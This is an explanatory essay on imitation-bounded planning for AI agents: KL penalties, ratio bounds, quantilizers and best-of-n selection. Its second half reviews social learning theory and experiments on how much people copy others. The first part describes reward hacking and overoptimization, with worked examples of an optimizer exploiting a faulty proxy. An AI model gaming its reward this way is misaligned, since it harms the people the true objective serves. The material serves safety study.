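# Imitation-bounded planning as a limit on how goal-directed an AI agent becomes

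## Planning, imitation and the problem of an imperfect goal

Imitation-bounded planning is a proposed design for artificial agents. Such an agent compares actions by their expected results, but it may choose only from, or only near, the things a human would plausibly do. Designers first train a model to imitate human behaviour, then limit how far the agent can depart from the distribution of behaviour the model has learned. This distribution is called the anchor, base distribution, base policy or reference policy. The aim is to keep much of the benefit of planning while avoiding the strange and harmful plans that an unrestricted search can find when its goal is slightly wrong. Developers already commonly use one version of this design when they hold a chatbot near a reference model while training it on human ratings.

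### Policies, rewards and planning

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat meant to hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts it learns a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F.

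Trial and error alone can produce that policy. A planning agent also has a model of the world, which it uses to predict the results of candidate actions before taking any. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes planning as a search for the sequence of actions, starting from the present state, that maximizes the total R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H), where R is the reward, the model predicts each next state s, and H is the planning horizon. Many agents then carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the horizon. Ten possible actions at each of six steps make a million sequences, most of which no person would consider. The same world model works with any reward function, so a designer can change the goal without retraining the model, but if the new goal contains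 a mistake, the agent will plan for the mistaken goal.

### Learning by imitation

An agent can also acquire a policy without a reward. In imitation learning, the learner receives records of what a demonstrator did in various situations and learns to match them. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict what the demonstrator would do next in a given situation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that ordinary language-model training is a special case. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. A model trained this way can serve as an anchor because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, which lets designers estimate how likely a human would be to take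 any given action.

An imitator may reproduce behaviour that some person once planned, but nothing in its training makes it rank actions by their consequences. It typically fails by drifting. A small error leads to a situation slightly outside the demonstrations, where the next error is likely to be larger, as when a self-driving car trained on human driving slowly leaves the road. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the model cannot represent the demonstrator exactly, next-token-style training objectives can produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. An anchor is therefore an estimate of human behaviour, and it is least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

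Demonstrations can also be used to infer a goal for the agent, which is easy to confuse with using them to limit its plans. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. This method puts no limit on the agent's plans, so an error in the inferred goal does the same damage as an error in a handwritten one.

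### When the goal is slightly wrong

Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they substitute a proxy reward, a measurable score that usually correlates with it. For chatbots, a second model typically provides this score by predicting which of two answers a human would prefer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that such a score is based on a finite set of comparisons, and that training then treats it as the objective itself.

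The essay *Don't over-optimize things* gives the example of Bob, who is planning a journey for Alice and cares only about how soon she reaches her hotel. Some attention to speed is useful, but Bob keeps searching for faster plans. If the driver speeds to the helipad, the trip takes 57 minutes. If the helicopter uses the closest bit of land, and Bob either pays the owners or has guards clear it without permission, the trip should take less than 55. Eventually he considers a private jet that takes off from the street outside, with a skydiving instructor who jumps with Alice onto the hotel roof. Each plan is faster than the last but worse for Alice. Bob never listed safety, legality or comfort as goals, because ordinary ways of travelling are safe, legal and comfortable enough.

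This is overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy reward so far that the true objective gets worse. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. Bob's plans really are faster, so the fault lies in using speed as the measure.

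*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation of why optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The possible policies form a region with hard edges, and the proxy and the true reward each increase in some direction across it. If the two directions are roughly the same, improving the proxy also improves the true reward until the policy reaches an edge and has to turn. Along the edge, the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods with a single parameter for optimization strength, the true reward changes direction at most once as that parameter increases. There is often a best setting, but it is hard to find because nobody can measure the true reward directly.

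*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of this danger. A system can produce three outputs, and its proxy mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that happens to favour the third.

| Output | Probability before optimization | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

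Anyone checking the proxy on typical outputs would find it sound, because C rarely appears and the proxy ranks A above B. An agent that maximizes the proxy produces C every time, so average quality falls from 0.74 before optimization to 0.40.

### What goal-directedness means

The damage a faulty proxy does depends on how hard the agent pursues it. Goal-directedness is the extent to which an agent's behaviour is shaped by what would advance a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure it as the share of its own capability that an agent uses. They subtract the score random actions would earn on a task from the agent's score, then divide by the same difference for an agent that used those capabilities in full. A result of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random. By this measure, a weak agent that uses all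 of its capability is more goal-directed than a strong agent that uses only part of its own.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested language models on building towers from blocks, including some tasks where the models could take only noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Most models scored below 1 for goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was just one step of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues do not consider every shortfall a defect. They regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI to use unsafe or unethical means to a distant end, and they note that, by ordinary ethical standards, goal-directedness should be only partial. For example, people should make money, but not by fraud.

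*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis "this system is optimizing such-and-such" predicts it better than chance. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so the measure captures how strongly the cheese governs the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

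*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. This is a serious objection to claims about an agent's goals, but a weaker one to an anchor, which limits the probabilities of actions, because designers can compute those probabilities without knowing what the goals are.

An imitation anchor directly limits one part of goal-directedness, the strength of selection, which is how much extra probability an action gains by scoring well. It does not correct another part, the content of the goal, so a faulty proxy remains as faulty as before. However, imitated behaviour does reflect some of the purposes and scruples of the people who produced it.

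An agent's goal-directedness also depends on how far ahead it plans. Designers often set this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward of 1 to 0.86 after fifteen steps. At a factor of 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the immediate reward. An anchor to human behavior does not necessarily shorten this horizon. An agent restricted to human-like actions can still rank them by their effects ten years later, and a long series of individually ordinary steps can add up to a plan no human would have made. How much the anchor limits the agent therefore depends largely on whether it covers single actions or whole plans.

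### Measuring departure from the anchor

A limit on departures needs a measure of departure, and the usual one is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a new policy P and an anchor Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all actions x. In words: take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each action than the anchor did, then average over the actions the new policy actually takes. Identical policies give zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

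Suppose the anchor is a fair coin and the new policy shows heads 90% of the time. Heads is now 1.8 times as likely and tails 0.2 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.53 − 0.16, about 0.37 nats. A coin that always lands heads is 0.69 nats from a fair one. The score of 0.19 for the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time is also a divergence in nats, measured from a mouse that moves at random. With an anchor, the divergence is measured from human behaviour instead of random behaviour.

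The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Measured from the biased coin to the fair one, it is 0.51 nats. Limits on agents normally put the agent first and the anchor second, which Lambert notes makes the penalty large when the agent often does what the anchor would rarely do. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the penalty is infinite if the agent ever takes it. Divergence also accumulates, reaching about 37 nats over a hundred flips of the biased coin, so a limit that sounds strict for one action may be loose over a lifetime, and vice versa.

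### Three places an anchor can enter

The agent can draw a set number of options from the anchor and choose the one with the highest proxy reward. If the anchor gives outputs A, B and C their original probabilities, five draws include C only about 10% of the time, and average true quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84. With a hundred draws, C is included 87% of the time, and average true quality drops to 0.47. The options are as human-like as before, but with more draws the agent is more likely to find C, which is rare and bad, and choose it for its high proxy reward.

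A ratio bound caps how many times likelier any option may become. If no option may more than double its probability, C can reach at most 4%. An agent maximizing the proxy then gives the other 96% to A, for an average quality of 0.88. If the cap is tenfold, C can rise to 20%, and average quality falls to 0.80. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of an anchor's actions, obey a ratio bound. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* describes a quantilizer anchored to human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

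Alternatively, designers can have the agent maximize proxy reward minus a penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for language models, this penalizes a policy for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. Always producing C diverges by 3.9 nats and always producing A by 0.7, but C earns only 0.02 more in proxy reward. A therefore scores higher than C under any penalty above about 0.006 per nat. A KL budget is a similar method that sets a fixed cap on total divergence.

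A KL limit can allow a large increase in the probability of a rare action where a ratio bound would not. Suppose the anchor would choose an action once in a million times and the agent chooses it once in a hundred. The action has become ten thousand times likelier, which any reasonable ratio bound would forbid, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence for the biased coin. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal if the action is catastrophic.

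All of these restraints limit how well the agent can perform. With a very heavy penalty, the agent behaves like the anchor, at an average quality of 0.74, when output A would have given 0.9. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, accept that staying near a trusted policy means giving up the best policies, but still call it a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic ones. Wang and colleagues object that it suppresses potentially valuable improvement and hides the deeper question of what the agent should be optimizing. Real designers must also choose the limit without knowing the true quality of each output. This leaves the questions of whether bounding an agent by human behaviour removes the danger of an imperfect goal, and how much capability the agent loses. The answer to the second depends on how much of what is worth doing already lies within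 the range of what people do, and people learn much of that range by copying one another.

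## When copying beats innovating: the theory

People and other animals can learn what works by trying things out or by copying someone who already knows. Researchers call learning from others, or from things others have made, social learning. Finding things out for oneself is innovation, which many papers call individual or asocial learning. Copying spares the learner the work and danger of trying things out, but a copied behaviour is only as good as the process that produced it. In one of the field's best-known models, copying spreads widely through a population but brings no benefit on average.

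### Rogers's paradox

The model comes from *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), in which the anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump living in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps innovate, giving up some fitness to find out what currently works and then doing it. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. Young snerdwumps inherit their way of learning, and whichever way gives higher fitness becomes more common. Rogers compares this to rats choosing food. A rat that samples unfamiliar things will sometimes poison itself, while a rat that eats only what its elders eat is safer but misses new foods.

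Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 1 and an outdated one is worth 0, and that innovating subtracts 0.4 while copying subtracts nothing. An innovator then earns 0.6, whatever the others do. Suppose also that the environment changes with probability 0.1 per generation. The first copier in a population of innovators copies someone who was right a generation ago. That behaviour still works with probability 0.9, so the copier earns 0.9 on average and copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older.

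Let p be the share of copiers and u the chance of change per generation. The probability that a copied behaviour began with an innovator exactly t generations ago is p^(t−1) · (1 − p), and the probability that nothing has changed since is (1 − u)^t. Multiplying the two and adding up over every t gives the copier's average payoff:

(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

The chance that a copied behaviour suits the current environment is 0.82 when half the population copies and 0.31 when 95% do. If everyone copied, it would fall to 0, because nobody would be checking the environment. Copying stops spreading when it does no better than innovating, which happens at p = (c − u) / (c(1 − u)), where p is the proportion of the population that copies, c is the payoff lost by innovating, and u is the chance that the environment changes in each generation. In this example, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1, so copiers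 settle at about 83% of the population, and the behaviour they copy is on average six generations old. If u is 0.3, copiers settle at about 36%. If u is 0.4 or above, copiers cannot spread, because even the first one would do no better than an innovator.

In all these cases the mean payoff is 0.6, the same as if nobody copied. At a change rate of 0.1, a third of the population is behaving in an outdated way, and the payoff lost to these errors exactly equals what the copiers gain by not innovating. Biologists call this Rogers's paradox because it conflicts with the common view that culture explains humanity's success. *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating the evolution of social learning, compares the copiers to scrounging birds, which follow other birds to food and add nothing to the flock's supply.

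Copying can even leave a population worse off. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, where each copier copied one of its eight neighbours and offspring settled next to their parents. When innovating carried a fairly large penalty, copiers took over almost the whole grid, and the mean payoff fell below that of a population of innovators. Copiers beside innovators had fresh information and did better than them, so the area occupied by copiers kept expanding, while copiers far from its edge copied one another's outdated behaviour. In a version where survival depended on payoff, the population shrank, and under strong selection it died out. However, copying could raise the mean payoff when the environment had only ten possible states, nearly right behaviour received some payoff, offspring started with their parents' behaviour,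 and the penalty for innovating was large enough.

Rogers concluded that if human culture is useful, the reason must be something his model leaves out, and he listed four candidates. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, and copiers do not favour better behaviours. Nobody improves on what they copy, and nobody considers the quality of the available information before deciding how to learn. Much of the later theory adds these missing features.

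### Copying first, then checking

*When does selection favor learning from the old?* divides Rogers's population into age groups and finds that the paradox remains. It cites earlier theory that culture raises a population's average payoff only if it makes individual learning less burdensome or more accurate. Copying does neither in Rogers's model, because every individual is either a copier or an innovator for life.

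Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added a critical learner, which copies first and innovates only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the same numbers as before, suppose that everyone learns this way and that neither copying nor noticing a failed copy reduces the payoff. In nine generations out of ten, the environment has not changed, so everyone copies the right behaviour and gets a payoff of 1. In the tenth, every copy fails, so everyone innovates and gets 0.6. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The table compares this with Rogers's model at several rates of change.

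| Chance of change per generation | Share of copiers in Rogers's model | Mean payoff in Rogers's model | Mean payoff if everyone is a critical learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

These figures assume that innovation always succeeds, but critical learning has an even greater advantage when innovation often fails. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the environment changes one generation in ten, only half of a population of innovators behaves correctly at any time. Under the equations in *Model 18*, 91% of critical learners do, because they keep the previous generation's successes and innovate only where it failed. This is a simple form of cumulative culture, the improvement of techniques over generations.

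The ability to recognise failure is a much stronger assumption. In the simulation *Rogers paradox a solution*, critical learners take over almost completely, but the program compares each copied behaviour with the true state of the environment and switches the learner to innovation if they differ. Real learners may not find out so easily, since the faults of a poor diet or a badly built boat can take years to appear. Some error is tolerable, since with a change rate of 0.1 and an innovation cost of 0.4, a population that noticed only half of its failed copies would still average 0.87. If it noticed only one in ten, it would average about 0.51, which is worse than if everyone innovated. Checking can also have a cost, and in this example the advantage over innovating would disappear if each check cost 0.36.

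Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always does better than pure copying and typically does better than pure innovation. Once common, it resists invasion by the other two unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often or copying takes much more resources than innovating. Its advantage also depends on copiers facing the same conditions as those they copy. When Rendell, Fogarty and Laland made conditions vary from place to place, critical learners often copied something unsuitable and then had to spend resources on innovating as well. Learners that innovated first, and copied only if that failed, did better over a wider range of resource requirements.

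### The social learning strategies tournament

Researchers using equations can compare only a few simple ways of learning. To test many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament with a €10,000 first prize and received 104 entries. Each entry was a strategy for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours had very high payoffs, most had low ones, and any payoff could change at any time.

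In each round, an agent made one of three moves. Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour the agent did not yet know. Observe revealed what one or more other agents were doing and its approximate payoff, sometimes with errors. Exploit performed a known behaviour and was the only move that earned anything, so an agent earned nothing in a round it spent learning. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average earnings had more offspring, which normally inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. The entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under many different conditions.

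The winner of both stages was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. When it learned, it almost always used Observe. It also trusted old information less. If an agent had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, the strategy estimated its present value as

w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where p is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. Take a behaviour that paid 10 when the agent saw it 20 rounds ago, in a world where the average is 2. If payoffs change 1% of the time, the estimate is 8.5, and the behaviour is still well worth using. At 10% it is only 3.0. Good strategies also spent few rounds learning and concentrated that learning in periods when payoffs had dropped.

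The organisers had not expected copying to do so well, especially since it took up a turn, just as innovating did. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves also taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it saw something it already knew. Copying beat innovating because an agent playing Exploit normally used the best behaviour it knew. Anyone watching therefore saw the best of several options, while an innovator got a random one. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviours has an average payoff about 1.5 times that of a single random behaviour, and the best of five about 2.3 times. When the organisers removed this filtering from the simulation, copying did poorly.

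Two further tests support this account. A version of *discountmachine* that could learn only by innovating came last among the finalists. In a direct contest with the original, it could establish itself only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round. Larger and more frequent copying errors hardly changed the rankings. Strategies that relied on copying did well even when Observe gave no useful information about payoffs, because the demonstrator's choice of behaviour was informative enough.

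Rogers's paradox persisted in the tournament. Strategies that did well in competition tended to produce lower average payoffs when everyone in the population used them, so winning did not mean that a strategy made the population better off. Strategies that relied entirely on copying kept payoffs high on their own only because copying errors occasionally introduced a new behaviour. Without those errors, they needed other strategies to innovate.

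The simulation also made important simplifications. Every agent faced the same payoffs, so what was best for the demonstrator was best for the copier too. Agents could not recognise one another, so they could not seek out known experts or avoid poor performers. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies might win if individuals could choose whom to copy or could interact directly.

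### Conditions that favour copying

In most models, copying does best when the environment is fairly stable. Rogers calculated that environmental changes would have to be 162 generations apart on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans, for 90% of a population to copy while behaviour kept a correlation of 0.9 with the environment. But an environment that hardly ever changes does not favour copying, because natural selection can then build in the right behaviour and no learning is necessary. Rogers suggests that hunting techniques suit copying because they go out of date slowly and are hard to work out alone. The best food to look for may change too quickly for tradition to be a good guide.

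Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2023), in *Social learning and memory*, trace the link between stability and copying to the assumption, unstated in most models, that each individual can hold only one behaviour at a time. They simulated 200 individuals in an environment that switched between two states. Faster change led to less copying, as usual, when individuals could hold only one behaviour. But it led to more copying when they could remember many behaviours and forget those they seldom used, since a useless behaviour might soon become useful again. This result depends on old conditions returning and on individuals knowing which state they are in, so remembering many behaviours helps little in a situation that nobody has met before.

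Copying is also more valuable when trial and error takes a lot of resources or is dangerous. In Rogers's model, when copying carries no penalty, it can spread only if the penalty for innovating is greater than the chance that the environment has changed. That penalty is very high when a mistake can kill, as with wild mushrooms. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) simulates mushroom foraging by learners who can take in only some of the features that separate edible species from poisonous ones. Copying extended lifespan most for learners of middling capacity. Demonstrators had the same limits as learners, so at very low capacity they knew too little to be worth following, and at high capacity learners could manage alone. In simple environments, low-capacity learners who revised their beliefs to fit other people's guesses died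 sooner than those who ignored those guesses.

Copying successful individuals works better than copying at random, but it can narrow the range of behaviour too early. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 trying to solve a problem. Each individual adopted a copied solution only if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change. On simple problems, groups that copied the best performer they saw were the fastest to find the best solution. On complex problems these groups led at first, but everyone soon had the same fairly good solution, which no small change could improve. Groups did better in the long run if each member looked at three others and copied the most common solution, because good ideas then spread more slowly, leaving time for exploration. Pure copying outperformed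 pure innovation only early on, and later fell behind because it could only spread solutions that somebody already had.

Copying a successful demonstrator helps only if the same behaviour would succeed for the copier. The spatial model of Rendell, Fogarty and Laland illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that a wrong behaviour brings no benefit, copying carries no penalty and the environment changes with probability 0.1. If all neighbours live in the same conditions, copying can spread once the penalty for innovating exceeds 0.1. If a neighbour's conditions match the copier's only 44% of the time, the penalty must exceed about 0.6.

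These models calculate how much copying would be most beneficial, but people do not necessarily copy that much. Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015) note in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* that several research groups have found that people in Western countries copied less than would have earned them the most.

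## How much people copy: the experiments

People often copy too little, even in laboratory tasks where payoffs are stable and the people they can observe are worth copying. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues searched the literature on five kinds of task for *Social information use and social information waste* (2021). They found 45 studies in which adults gave too little weight to what others knew or did, and four in which adults gave it too much.

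### Too little copying in the laboratory

The simplest of these tasks is taking advice. A participant estimates the height of Mount Everest, sees another participant's estimate and can then revise their own. If neither person has reason to think the other knows more, the best revision is to move halfway towards the other's estimate. Researchers call the fraction of the distance a participant moves the weight of advice. Morin and colleagues collected 40 advice-taking experiments, and all of them found an average weight below 0.5 in at least one condition. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, 132 participants who estimated percentages gave a peer's answer an average weight of 0.37. They moved further when they were unsure and when the peer was confident.

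A shortfall of that size does little harm. If the two estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, and w is the weight given to advice, the variance of the revised estimate is (1 − w)² + w² times the variance of a single estimate. This multiple is 1 for someone who ignores the advice, 0.50 for someone who moves halfway and 0.53 for someone who moves 37% of the way, who therefore gets 93% of the available improvement. But an average doesn't show how many people use no advice at all. In one experiment that Morin and colleagues describe, 20 of 55 participants always declined to look at free information about other people's choices, although following it would have improved their own.

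People lose more when doing well means following others against their own evidence. In one game, an experimenter secretly picks one of two urns with different mixes of coloured balls. Players take turns to guess which urn it is, each after privately seeing one ball from it and hearing all the earlier guesses. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. In situations where the pooled data showed that players would do best to follow the others and ignore their own ball, they earned only 53% of the possible payoff, little more than random guessing would have earned them. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, object that Weizsäcker estimated how informative the balls were instead of using the true values, which could make sensible choices look like mistakes. A player who trusts the private ball can also break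 a chain of wrong guesses. However, *Majority rules* notes that most chains of matching guesses are right, so breaking them is usually a mistake.

A third task is closer to real technology. Participants set the height, width, thickness, shape and colour of a virtual arrowhead and test it on a series of hunts, each worth up to 1,000 points. Several designs score higher than any similar design, so a participant who makes only small changes can get stuck with an arrowhead that is only fairly good. On each hunt, participants can adjust their own design or copy one of five demonstrators whose scores they can see.

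Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, gave this task to 80 students at a British university and let 60 of them copy. By the last hunt of a season, those 60 were scoring about 160 points more than the others in the easier version, where a nearly right design earned a nearly full score, and about 230 more in the harder version, where it earned hardly anything extra. Yet they copied on only 25% of hunts in the easier version and 31% in the harder one, even though those who copied more scored higher. The incentive to copy was weak, however, because always copying earned only about 50 pence more than never copying over the whole experiment. Some students may have preferred designing their own arrowheads to earning the extra money.

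### China and the West

Nearly all the early evidence of under-copying came from Western countries. Mesoudi and colleagues therefore gave the arrowhead task to 292 students in four groups: 76 British students, 70 Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain, 73 students in Hong Kong and 73 in Chaozhou, a smaller city in mainland China. Each group could copy demonstrators from its own culture.

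In the first two seasons of 30 hunts, the best design stayed the same. The odds that a mainland student would copy on a given hunt were about 2.2 times the odds for a British student. Mesoudi and colleagues' statistical model of the first season implies that British men copied on about 14% of hunts and mainland men on about 26%. Students in Hong Kong and Chinese students in Britain copied about as often as the British, which makes an inherited difference unlikely. The researchers suggest that contact with Western culture had changed how these two groups learned. Their questionnaire on individualism did not predict who copied, so the study does not show what had changed.

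In the third season, the best design changed three times without warning. The British, Hong Kong and immigrant groups copied more than before, nearly as much as the mainland group, whose rate stayed the same. They did so even though copying should have become less attractive, because a demonstrator's design could be out of date. They may have copied more because they no longer trusted their own designs.

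The comparison shows that British or American rates of copying don't represent humans in general. Even in the mainland group, many students probably copied too little, since those who copied more earned higher scores in the first two seasons.

Later evidence from India also suggests that the problem extends beyond the West. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people in Chennai to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In some rounds, participants drew two sets of balls themselves. In others, they drew one set, a partner drew the second, and the two could then talk. Partners split the payment for accuracy equally, so neither had any reason to hide or ignore information. Yet participants' guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

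Poor communication did not cause the gap, which grew to 87% when the experimenter told participants exactly what their partner had drawn. In a second experiment with 292 people in Chennai, participants sat beside their partner and watched the draws, and the gap was still 41%. A simpler online version with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States produced a gap of 17%. The versions differed too much to show whether Indians discount other people's information more than Westerners do, but participants in all three countries discounted it.

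### Why people discount what others know

The online experiment suggests that people give others' information less weight because they trust information more when they acted to get it. Participants who clicked a button to make their own draws gave their partner's draws 17 to 19% less weight. When the draws instead appeared automatically, labeled as theirs or their partner's, the gap shrank to 4%, which could have been chance. People are mostly unaware of this effect. Of the participants, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but Conlon and colleagues found a gap of 15% among them.

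Distrust is a more obvious explanation, and people do discount advice more when the adviser might gain by misleading them. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, found that competition between players made advice less honest and less influential. But people also under-copy when nobody stands to gain from deceiving them. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, tested whether people regard copied information as inherently riskier. In an online farming game, 240 British adults learned what two crops yielded, either by growing them or by watching other players' harvests. They then chose repeatedly between the crop they thought better and a guaranteed payment. If people distrusted what they learned from others, they should have taken the guaranteed payment more often after watching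 than after growing, but the study found no reliable difference. The other players were anonymous names on a screen, so participants may hardly have thought of this information as coming from people.

Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests that entertainment may matter more. In many earlier experiments, participants who worked alone got to play the game, while those who copied just watched. That explanation would fit both the effect of the button and the arrowhead students' willingness to give up a few pence.

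An individual's mistake may also benefit the group. In the model from *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, people who rely on their own judgment hold less accurate beliefs, but they gain influence because others want a variety of opinions to learn from. Rogers's copiers needed innovators for a similar reason.

### Programming contests

Laboratory tasks last about an hour and have a best answer that the experimenter knows. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) studied a less artificial setting, 19 week-long programming contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012. The problems resembled finding the shortest route through many cities, where programmers can keep improving on one another's solutions without reaching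 a perfect one. As soon as someone submitted a valid entry, everyone else could see its code and score and copy as much of it as they liked. In all, 1,964 people submitted 45,793 valid entries.

The researchers measured how many lines of code each entry shared with the leading entry at the time, then compared contestants who took the lead at least once with those who never did. Contestants whose entries were always unlike the leading entry hardly ever took the lead, and those whose entries were always very close to it rarely did. The most successful group's entries ranged from near copies of the leading entry to entirely different programs.

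Similarity runs from 0, for no shared lines, to 1, for identical programs. In the statistical model, with the other measures held equal, raising a contestant's average similarity to the leading entry by 0.1 multiplied the odds of ever taking the lead by about 1.4. Widening the range between the contestant's least and most similar entries by 0.1 multiplied those odds by about 1.5. Successful contestants copied more than the others on average and also varied more in how much they copied.

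This evidence is weaker than an experiment would be. Contestants who took the lead submitted ten times as many entries on average, and submitting more entries gives a contestant a wider range and more chances to lead. The model did not separate these effects. Good programmers may also have judged better when to abandon the leading solution. If so, a weaker programmer who imitated their mixture of habits would gain less.

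Most entries that took the lead were slightly modified versions of the previous leader. A handful were very different and brought larger improvements, which other contestants then copied and refined. The contestants who submitted these very different entries seldom worked in isolation and also took part in the refining.

Contestants copied more from people who had once led, even from their unsuccessful entries, and even after Miu and colleagues allowed for differences in score. The effect carried over from one contest to another. Some contestants also kept submitting poor programs of their own when copying would have given them a better score.

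### Learning when to copy

Theorists often treat rules such as "copy the majority" or "copy the successful" as fixed habits. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, argue that people learn such rules from reward, in the same way that they learn which foods taste good. In their model, a hunter who is deciding whether to go after rabbits estimates the value of doing so as

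Q(rabbit) = s_rabbit · w_rabbit + s_others · w_others,

where s_rabbit might be the size of a rabbit the hunter has seen, and s_others is the share of other people who hunt rabbits. The weights w record how well each feature has predicted reward in the past. If the hunter sides with the majority and does better than expected, w_others rises. If the hunter does well by siding with the minority, it falls. A positive weight produces a person who follows majorities, a negative weight produces a contrarian, and a weight of zero produces someone who ignores what others do.

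The researchers tested this in six experiments with 1,941 people. In one, 285 participants repeatedly chose between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. For half the participants, the majority favoured the square that gave a reward more often, and for the other half it favoured the worse square. Everyone then chose between two new colours that gave rewards equally often. On the first choice, 92% of those who had seen the majority favour the better square followed the new majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen it favour the worse one. In another experiment, when other people's choices and their payoffs favoured different options, participants tended to follow whichever cue had predicted reward before.

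What people learned about the majority's reliability carried over to an advice-taking task. Those who had seen a reliable majority gave another person's estimate a median weight of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for those who had seen an unreliable one. Across all six experiments, the learning model explained participants' choices better than a model with fixed rules.

These results are consistent with people starting out with some inclination to copy. The model allows for an initial preference for the majority, which may be why nearly a third of participants still followed the majority after it had misled them. *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning* (Vostroknutov, Polonio and Coricelli, 2018) also found that people differ in how well they can judge whom to copy. Participants with middling or high scores on a reasoning test copied a competent demonstrator more than a less competent one after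 only watching the demonstrators' choices. Those with low scores did so only when they could see the demonstrator's own test score.

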